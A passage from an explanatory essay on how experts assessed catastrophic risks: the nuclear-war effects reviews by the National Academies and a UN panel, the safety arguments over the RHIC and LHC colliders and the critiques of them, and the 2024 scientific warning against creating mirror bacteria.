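The committee judged that uncertainty was greatest for fires and smoke and for the effects on people, and noted that it accumulates at every step in between. Its main recommendation was a model intercomparison project, in which several teams run their own models on identical inputs. Climate scientists have run such projects for decades. One could help with the soot dispute, because if every team simulated the same burning city, any remaining disagreement would have to come from the models.

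According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear*, speakers at the launch asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That is reasonable advice for planning, but the extreme cases are the reason to study a catastrophic risk at all. The committee also wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, to convene the experts who would write the war scenarios and to coordinate the mapping of combustible material in cities. The agency has the expertise and the classified data, but it is also the body whose work would look worst if the effects proved severe.

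In 1985 the committee members feared that readers would take a report without conclusions as a refutation of nuclear winter. Their successors accepted that risk and published such a report. They may have been right that they could not give an honest estimate, but a government that wanted to know how dangerous a regional war would be learned mainly which research to fund, with no ranking by priority.

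### The United Nations panel

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up an independent panel with a wider task. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the members must examine the effects of a nuclear war locally, regionally and globally, from the first days to decades later. The task covers radioactive fallout, which the National Academies' committee had to leave out, as well as climate, health, farming and the world economy. The resolution also lets the panel commission new studies, including modelling, so it could fill some of the gaps that the American committee only listed.

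The United Nations appointed a panel of 21 members from a range of scientific fields to study nuclear war. It had last published such a broad study in 1988. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reported that the panel has seven working groups and meets every three months. In April 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke about the panel's work at a side event hosted by Ireland and New Zealand, which had sponsored the resolution that created it. Members were due to meet again in Geneva in September. Their report goes to the General Assembly in 2027, so the panel has not yet given its findings or said what is most uncertain.

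The panel's report will have to persuade governments that didn't want it. Some nuclear-armed states opposed the panel, which the campaign group Reaching Critical Will took as proof that they knew how devastating their weapons were and wanted to hide it. Those states may instead have expected a hostile report, and some of the panel's statements make that suspicion more understandable. Tomonaga, a member, told reporters at the launch that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". No academy study since 1985 has reached that conclusion, and he announced it before the working groups had done their research.

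## How physicists argued that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth

When people asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed to similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are mostly atomic nuclei moving at nearly the speed of light, have been striking the Moon, the planets and the stars for billions of years. Physicists used this record to make a bounding argument: if such collisions could cause a disaster, they would have caused one already, so the probability must be below some very small figure. Bethe had made a cruder comparison in 1946, when he pointed out that stars do not explode.

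The first such review was done privately at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which created the Bevalac, an accelerator for studying very dense nuclear matter, in 1974. Kapusta, in *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators*, recalls that an internal committee considered whether the accelerator might produce "Lee-Wick density isomers", a hypothetical form of unusually dense matter, and so destroy the Earth. The committee thought this a remote possibility and advised going ahead. *Physics Today* mentioned the episode in 1993, which put the writers on the target list of the Unabomber, who was sending bombs to scientists.

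### The letters to *Scientific American*

In March 1999 *Scientific American* described the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to finish on Long Island. RHIC would collide gold nuclei head-on. For an instant their protons and neutrons would melt into the quarks they are made of and the gluons that bind those quarks. Matter was in this state in the first microseconds after the Big Bang.

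Wong writes in *The Safety of Strangelets* that letters from worried readers "inundated" the magazine. Raizes names two of the writers in *An Overview of Potential Dangers Arising From High Energy Experiments*: Michael Cogill, who feared that the collider might alter the nature of things irreversibly, and Walter Wagner, who asked about miniature black holes. In the July issue, the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, answered that black holes were not a credible danger. But he also wrote, in a passage that the law professor Johnson (2009) quotes in *The Black Hole Case*, that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets, small lumps of a new and stable form of matter. Wilczek compared them with ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but that month *The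 Sunday Times* in London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

Before the end of July, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed a panel of four physicists: Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself. They reported in September that there was no danger, and Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) relayed the conclusion to other physicists. A revised version of the panel's report appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 2000, the year the collider started up. Outsiders could therefore check the panel's work, unlike the Bevalac committee's, and they soon found mistakes in it.

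### Black holes, a new vacuum and strangelets

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, dealt with three fears, and answered each in a different way.

For black holes they relied on a short calculation. A black hole is an object so dense that not even light can escape it. If a mass *M* sits inside a radius *R*, with *G* the strength of gravity and *c* the speed of light, a black hole forms when the quantity

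*k* = 2*GM* / (*Rc*²)

reaches 1. The panel exaggerated the danger by assuming that all the energy of a collision ended up in the smallest possible volume, and still gave *k* as only 10⁻²². The inputs they list actually yield about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the printed figure seems to contain a slip of eleven powers of ten, though in the direction that overstates the danger. Either number is hopelessly far from 1. The panel wrote that accelerators able to come anywhere near the threshold were "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

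The second fear concerned empty space. Physicists think that the vacuum has a structure and might exist in more than one state, as water can be liquid or ice. If ours is not the most stable state, a violent enough collision might tip it into another, and the change would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that theory alone could not give a decisive answer here, so they counted collisions. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated how often cosmic rays have struck one another in the part of the universe from which such a change would already have reached us. The updated figure was about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If *N* natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance per collision is probably not much above 1/*N*, so for *n*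 collisions in the machine

*P* < *n* / *N* = (2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and counting only gold nuclei raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

The panel spent most of its effort on the third fear, strangelets, which are small lumps of "strange matter". Ordinary matter consists of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain heavier strange quarks, and it may exist under the enormous pressure inside neutron stars. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be stable even without that pressure. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged atomic nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Physicists knew of nothing certain to stop this growth, which might convert the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

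Four things would have to be true for this to happen:

1. Strange matter is stable without outside pressure.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in the surrounding material.
3. Collisions between heavy nuclei can make such lumps.
4. The lumps have a negative charge.

Jaffe and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that a collider could make a dangerous strangelet, a lump of matter containing strange quarks. Searches in nature and at earlier accelerators had found no strangelets. Surface effects should make small ones unstable, just as they weaken small nuclei. Because strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, a strangelet should contain fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. Electrons would then surround it as they do any other nucleus, and it would be harmless. A hot collision was also unlikely to produce a strangelet, much as a furnace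 is unlikely to produce an ice cube. Using a method it thought overstated the yield, the panel calculated that it would take about 10⁴⁶ collisions to produce one typical dangerous strangelet. Wong reports that Jes Madsen, a Danish physicist, strengthened the case in 2000 by showing that medium-sized strangelets must be positively charged.

These arguments were good, but they all depended on a theory of quarks that was too difficult to solve exactly. In a commentary in *Nature*, the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm fears of total disaster. So the panel also looked for astronomical evidence.

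### What the Moon can show

The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, so iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei in its soil about 60 billion times a second with at least the energy of collisions at Brookhaven's older accelerator, the AGS. Over five billion years that makes 10²⁸ collisions, and they have not destroyed the Moon. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10²⁸ gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ on the probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth.

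That limit is too optimistic because it ignores how fast the strangelets would be moving. In RHIC, two nuclei meet head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one and the debris flies forward, so a strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and start growing. The panel allowed for this by assuming that strangelets made on the Moon were a million times less likely to survive than those made in the collider. Their answer then depended on which lunar collisions they thought were similar enough to those in RHIC to count.

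| Lunar collisions counted | Number in 5 billion years | Effective number after allowing for break-up | Upper limit on disaster during RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

The last row most closely matches the actual experiment, but its limit of 1 rules nothing out. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row, arguing that strangelets should form more easily at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good a heavy nucleus as gold. That is reasonable, but it uses theory to choose the evidence that was supposed to make up for doubts about theory. They admitted that on worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

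### Collisions between the stars

Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had tried to do without the Moon. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that leave their products nearly at rest. Cosmic rays in space sometimes run into each other head-on with almost equal energies, and a strangelet made that way would drift slowly through the galaxy until a new star swept it up. It would then consume the star in an explosion brighter than a supernova. Let *p* be the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. The argument then runs as follows:

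1. In ten billion years, cosmic rays would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. The gas that forms a star like the Sun fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so an average star would contain 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets.
3. A typical galaxy has 25 billion stars. Spread over ten billion years, that makes 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* exploding stars a year.
4. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed if half as many again had been of some unknown type. The extra explosions must therefore number fewer than 2.5 × 10⁻³ a year.

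Dividing the last figure by the one before it gives *p* < 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of disaster would be below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 50 million) over ten years.

Most of the assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. Dar and colleagues supposed that only the heaviest nuclei make strangelets, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at low speed, which is the opposite of what theorists expected. Jaffe and colleagues thought this overcautious and calculated that more natural assumptions would lower the limit to below 10⁻²¹.

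The supernova argument optimistically assumed that a strangelet would last for the millions of years it needs to end up in a star. If it decayed after, say, a thousandth of a second, it would vanish harmlessly in space, but in the collider it would have time to stop in the shielding and begin to grow. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that in this case the supernova limit "evaporates", although they found the idea contrived. They thanked two people for correspondence on the point: Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, and Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped to start the dispute.

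### How small is small enough?

Kent's main complaint in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) was about what the limits on the risk meant. He multiplied them by the six billion people then alive. A chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven panel's weakest usable limit, 10⁻⁵, gives 60,000. These are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent agreed that the true risk was probably zero. But anyone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance should be willing to accept a risk of that size, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

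Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But their upper limit on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so it allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth within that time. The Brookhaven panel wrote in the first version of their paper that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such phrases, tightened the calculation tenfold, and stated that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

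In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how four able physicists could have made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to produce a disaster, then on the panel's most cautious figures cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving that is about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival looks very reassuring. But if RHIC had only a one in 10,000 chance of producing a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about one dangerous strangelet, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a one in 10,000 risk. At 95% confidence, the 3/*n* rule that applied to millions of harmless DNA clones also applies here, and would make every limit in the table about three times weaker.

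Kent proposed adapting the British standard for nuclear waste sites, which set a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If killing six billion people is worse in proportion to the number of deaths, the equivalent limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the loss of future generations would tighten it to around 10⁻²². The upper bound on the risk derived from supernovae was two million times weaker than even the looser of these limits.

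The leader of the CERN team, Alvaro De Rújula, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. This is hard to defend, since insurers and safety regulators routinely make similar calculations. Officials at both laboratories discussed a better answer, the "asteroid test". The probability that an asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction will hit Earth is about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year, so a collider with a much lower risk would add little to the existing danger. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The fact that everyone dies eventually would not excuse running a factory that killed 10,000 bystanders a year.

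The most convincing reply came from Jaffe and colleagues, who said they had never relied mainly on the limits. They wrote that "no limit is possible" if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Imagining a strangelet with exactly the properties needed to be consistent with all the evidence does not make it more likely to exist. Kent called this position possibly defensible, but noted that the laboratory had first made a different case to the public. He also conceded that his own threshold left out the benefits of the research, which might include discoveries that save lives. Kent's arithmetic was right, and his figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is best read as a starting point for a debate that the laboratories had not held.

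### Why our own survival proves little

Another weakness of the bounding argument is that observers can exist only in places that have not been destroyed. If the vacuum collapsed every 10,000 years in a typical region of space, every surviving observer would still see a long past without a collapse. Tegmark and Bostrom made this point briefly in *Nature* in 2005 (*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*), five years after RHIC had started running.

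Observer selection bias does not affect all the evidence equally. If a strangelet had destroyed a distant star, people on Earth could have seen it, so the supernova count is fair evidence. But a collapse of the vacuum would arrive at the speed of light, without warning, and leave nobody to record it. The Brookhaven report's lowest risk estimate, 2 × 10⁻³⁶, was for vacuum collapse and therefore relied on the most biased evidence.

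Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, looked for evidence without this bias. For black holes and strangelets they used the survival of other planets and of very old stars. For the vacuum they used the date of the Earth's birth. Suppose that catastrophes strike at random, on average once every *τ* years. A region of space then survives for a time *t* with probability

exp(−*t*/*τ*)

If *τ* were short, few regions would last long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined the survival formula with an estimate of when habitable planets form, and found that if *τ* were 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less often than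 about once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in accelerators, and so put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent pointed out another gap, in the first version of their paper. A strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so the date the Earth formed cannot be used to estimate how often such events happen. In an extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes, and used the formation date only to estimate the risk of vacuum decay. Kent also argued that the factor of 1,000 should be 10 on the most cautious reading of the Brookhaven figures, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

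By the same reasoning, the years that colliders have run without incident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, at least when the feared disaster would leave no witnesses.

### Why CERN turned to dead stars

By then CERN was building a larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). It would collide protons with seven times the energy of its nearest rival, and lead nuclei with 28 times the energy of RHIC's collisions. The LHC also revived the fear of black holes, which the Brookhaven panel had thought the easiest danger to dismiss.

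The panel's black hole calculation assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Scott Thomas worked out what would happen if there were extra, hidden dimensions, as some versions of string theory suggest. Gravity could then be far stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might produce a black hole every second. Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg made a similar prediction. The four physicists were excited about a possible discovery and were not issuing a warning, but producing black holes in a collider, a "pipe dream" in 1999, now seemed possible.

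CERN asked six scientists, one of them from CERN, to study the hazards. They reported in 2003 that under the new theories the LHC would make black holes, but that these would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had shown in 1974 that black holes should give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest should do so fastest. Nearly all physicists believe this, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had done much to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation "remains an open question". When critics of the LHC cited the paper, Unruh told *The New York Times* that they had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN still needed an argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong.

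The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions could not show that black holes made in the LHC would be harmless because, as with strangelets, their speeds could differ. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel at nearly the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge it would pass through the Earth and out the other side. Some of those made in the LHC might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

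In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, built a defence in three layers, which Ord and colleagues set out clearly:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Matter slows down charged objects, so the Earth would already have stopped and captured charged black holes made by cosmic rays. Only a black hole that sheds its charge rapidly but does not evaporate could be harmless in nature and dangerous in a collider, and current physics makes that combination very unlikely.
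3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, their rate of growth would matter. When the extra dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer to eat the Earth than the Earth has left. When they reach further, growth could be fast, but then black holes would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars.

White dwarfs and neutron stars are the remains of dead stars. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. Both are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, and cosmic rays have been hitting them for a very long time. Yet astronomers see white dwarfs much older than they could be if stable black holes were consuming them. This evidence also avoids the bias that Tegmark and Bostrom identified, because people on Earth would survive the loss of a distant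 white dwarf.

CERN's second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), came out in the same month and confirmed and extended the conclusions of 2003. It included new evidence on strangelets from RHIC, where the particles produced fitted simple models of a hot gas. Anything as cold and fragile as a strangelet was very unlikely to form in those conditions. Physicists have kept using the method since. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) applied it to a proposed collider with seven times the LHC's energy and checked black hole production in several settings that nobody had considered before.

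### What if the argument is wrong?

The LHC was the test case for Ord and colleagues' formula, in which *X* is the disaster and *A* the soundness of the safety argument:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The supernova argument shows what this does in practice. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that the whole argument is flawed is about 0.3%. Suppose that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

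P(*X*) ≈ (2 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.997) + (0.001 × 0.003) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

The resulting risk is 150 times the published limit, which raises the expected deaths from 120 to about 18,000. Almost all of the risk now comes from the second term, so a supernova limit a million times stronger would hardly change the total.

Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the LHC would have to be to meet a given limit on risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the chance that CERN's argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, a generously low figure, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody was entitled to assume that without a further argument.

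A physicist should object that a mistake in a calculation about supernovae does not create strangelets, and that the four conditions for a strangelet disaster would still have to hold. If each independently had a one in a hundred chance of being true, the chance of all four would be one in 100 million. Using that figure in the formula instead of one in a thousand makes the second term 3 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the published limit. The whole dispute is over the value of P(*X* | not *A*), for which nobody has good evidence. The conditions are also not fully independent, because a serious error in the theory of quarks could affect several of them at once.

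Confident experts in physics have sometimes left something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb at Los Alamos expected an explosion of four to eight megatons. It reached 15 because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The collider literature also contains smaller errors, including one by Kent, its sternest critic. His published paper gave the panel's weakest limit as twice its true value, and he corrected it in 2015 after a query from Eric Johnson. None of these errors affects whether the Earth is safe, but they suggest that one in 10,000 is a low estimate of the error rate per step.

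In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The argument may imply that figure if every part of it is right, but nobody could reasonably be that confident that every part is right.

Ord and colleagues nevertheless praised the structure of Giddings and Mangano's case, in which each argument is meant to hold if the one before it fails. The third would hold even if physicists were wrong about Hawking radiation. Building a case this way is a far better use of effort than further lowering a single upper limit on the risk.

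### Physicists as judges of their own experiments

All four members of the Brookhaven panel were particle physicists, and one of them had started the strangelet scare. The CERN theorists who declared RHIC safe worked for a laboratory that also planned to collide heavy nuclei. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 review worked at CERN. For its answer about stable black holes, the review relied largely on a paper co-written by one of its members, Mangano.

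Johnson explains why particle physicists might have felt threatened. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many people lost their careers. Mangano said in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Johnson also observes that the laboratories commissioned safety arguments in response to press attention and published them in time for the machines to start. When a weakness appeared in an argument, physicists quietly replaced it with a new one and expressed the same certainty.

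Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had consulted about collider risks seemed to worry more about public relations than about complete objectivity. He agreed, however, that simple calculations ruled out the danger of black holes at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC).

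Physicists argued that only particle physicists have the training to follow the arguments, and that they were unanimous. The best-known critics of the LHC were an astrophysicist, a specialist in chaos theory and a professor of mathematics. Deliberate deceit by the physicists is very hard to believe, because anyone who concealed a real danger would die along with everybody else. Ord and colleagues describe a more likely problem, which is that people who expect a particular answer tend to check their work less carefully once they reach it.

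The need for training is a strong reason to have particle physicists decide whether strangelets can carry a negative charge, but not to have them decide how large a risk of killing everyone is acceptable. The Brookhaven panel went wrong by making that second decision. Richard Posner, an American judge, attempted a cost-benefit analysis of RHIC in 2004 and concluded that it was probably not worth the risk. The US federal courts never had to rule on such a question. When opponents of the LHC sued in Hawaii, the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

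Open publication partly compensated for the lack of independence. Because the safety arguments were public, Kent could correct the Brookhaven panel, Tegmark and Bostrom could find the bias in the evidence, and doubts about Hawking radiation could lead CERN to make a better argument. Giddings, who had helped to create the black hole problem, then did as much as anyone to solve it. But most of this checking happened after the laboratories had made up their minds and, for RHIC, much of it happened after the collider was running.

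Kent wanted to reverse the order, with society first agreeing on an acceptable limit on risk. Researchers, joined by people with no stake in the experiment, would then find out whether they could guarantee that limit, well before anyone built the machine. Ord and colleagues likewise called for a group that included experts from outside physics. CERN's 2008 review, written entirely by physicists, did not state what level of risk would have been too high.

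## How Science published a warning about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them

As far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria have never existed in nature. Nobody can therefore defend making them the way physicists could defend their colliders, by pointing out that similar collisions had already occurred naturally many times.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, the amino acids that make up proteins are almost exclusively left-handed in nature, and sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Given food it could use, it should live as an ordinary bacterium does, because its parts would still fit one another. But they would fit poorly with the molecules of every other living thing.

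In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained that evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory. The absence of mirror organisms from nature therefore doesn't show that they would die out if someone made them.

### Why mirror bacteria might spread unchecked

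Whether bacteria take over a body or a pond depends on how fast they multiply and how fast something kills them. If *g* is the growth rate, *k* the death rate and *N*₀ the starting number, then after a time *t* the number of bacteria is

*N* = *N*₀ × exp((*g* − *k*)*t*)

When *k* is larger than *g*, the bacteria die out, as usually happens to the microbes that regularly enter a healthy person through small breaks in the skin or gut. Adamala and colleagues feared that *k* would be very low for mirror bacteria, so even a slow-growing strain could keep multiplying. If a single cell and its descendants divided once a day and none died, there would be about a trillion cells after 40 days, given enough food.

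They expected mirror bacteria to have a low death rate because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that almost all the microbial molecules known to trigger the human body's first immune defences are chiral, meaning that they differ in shape from their mirror images. Experiments have also shown that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that help start an antibody response. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to consume them.

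Mirror bacteria seemed able to grow because some common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Yasmine Belkaid, an immunologist who heads the Institut Pasteur in Paris and signed the article, told AAI that one of the group's most important findings was that mirror bacteria would have more to eat than scientists had thought.

The experts at Falmouth in 1977 were reassured about recombinant *E. coli* partly because a microbe needs many traits working together to cause disease. Adamala and colleagues thought a mirror bacterium might not need those traits, because they help a microbe overcome defences that would barely respond to a mirror one. This is the most alarming step in their argument and one of the least certain. AAI lists some defences that depend less on handedness, including part of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attacks microbes.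 Nobody knows whether immune cells could swallow and kill a mirror bacterium.

### How some of its supporters turned against the idea

The first warning came in 1992, soon after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, when a letter in *Science* pointed out that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quotes the letter's advice that the makers of such life "consider these matters in detail before getting started", but hardly anyone did so for about 25 years.

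*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how that changed. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute. He also said that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson had complained of a similar gap at Asilomar in 1975. The NSF awarded a grant for work towards mirror cells, and one of the recipients was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota.

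In the same year, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried and told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, over dinner in February 2022. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to look for flaws in the argument, and none of them found any. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was initially unworried because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that the body must first detect the bacteria.

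Scientists who changed their minds, like Adamala and Glass, are persuasive because they were giving up work they had wanted to do. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because specialists who heard the argument and remained unconvinced had no reason to sign the warning.

### What the signers published and recommended

*Science* published the article online on 12 December 2024 as a Policy Forum commentary with 38 authors from ten countries. Two authors wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. The article says that some signers had seen creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, but doesn't say how many. The manuscript was titled *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. The word "unprecedented" was cut from the title before publication but stayed in the text.

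A Policy Forum is too short to prove a claim of this size, so the group released a 299-page technical report at the same time through Stanford University's online repository. It also supplied a version of the article that cited specific sections of the report. The main evidence was in a document that no journal had published, but critics could read it at once. In 1983, critics had to wait almost eight weeks for the paper behind Sagan's article on nuclear winter.

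The signers made several recommendations:

- Nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, and funders should announce that they will not pay for attempts.
- Governments and scientists should prevent the production of certain key components, and consider new laws and some monitoring of purchases.
- Most research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells should continue without new restrictions.
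- Scientists might study detection and defences openly and internationally, without making any mirror bacteria.

At Asilomar, Sydney Brenner had proposed working with weakened bacteria. Adamala and colleagues rejected that approach for mirror bacteria because evolution or human error might defeat the safeguards, and somebody could later remove them on purpose.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" gave no probability of disaster. The scientists wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Like the signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, they could not estimate the probability of disaster but tried to keep the burden of the precaution small. They thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least ten years away and expected few benefits from them that chemists could not get by other means.

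They were much vaguer about what would change their minds. They wrote that the ban should stand unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers, but they did not name an experiment or result that would qualify. A full test would require a mirror bacterium, so anyone who wanted the ban lifted would have to rely on indirect evidence without knowing how much they would need.

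### Who took up the warning

Institutions responded quickly, given how far off the danger was. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, and Ornes report most of the decisions below. The Institut Pasteur and Renaissance Philanthropy announced their own decisions.

| Body | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar anniversary meeting | February 2025 | An entreaty against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk |
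| Chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee | June 2025 | Researchers should not try to create mirror life |
| UKRI, Britain's public research funder | October 2025 | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | November 2025 | Will not fund research towards mirror organisms |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | By February 2026 | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
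| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | March 2026 | Issued a brief on the risks |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | By April 2026 | Will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe |

Some of these responses were not independent of the people who raised the alarm. Signers helped to set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that has arranged conferences on the subject with institutions where some of them work. The first was at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025 and the second in Manchester that September, and the fund planned another for Singapore in autumn 2026. Drew Endy, who signed the article, also helped to lead the Asilomar anniversary meeting. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024) records a $30,000 grant for the dialogues, so Sloan had backed the discussion before it ruled out paying for the research.

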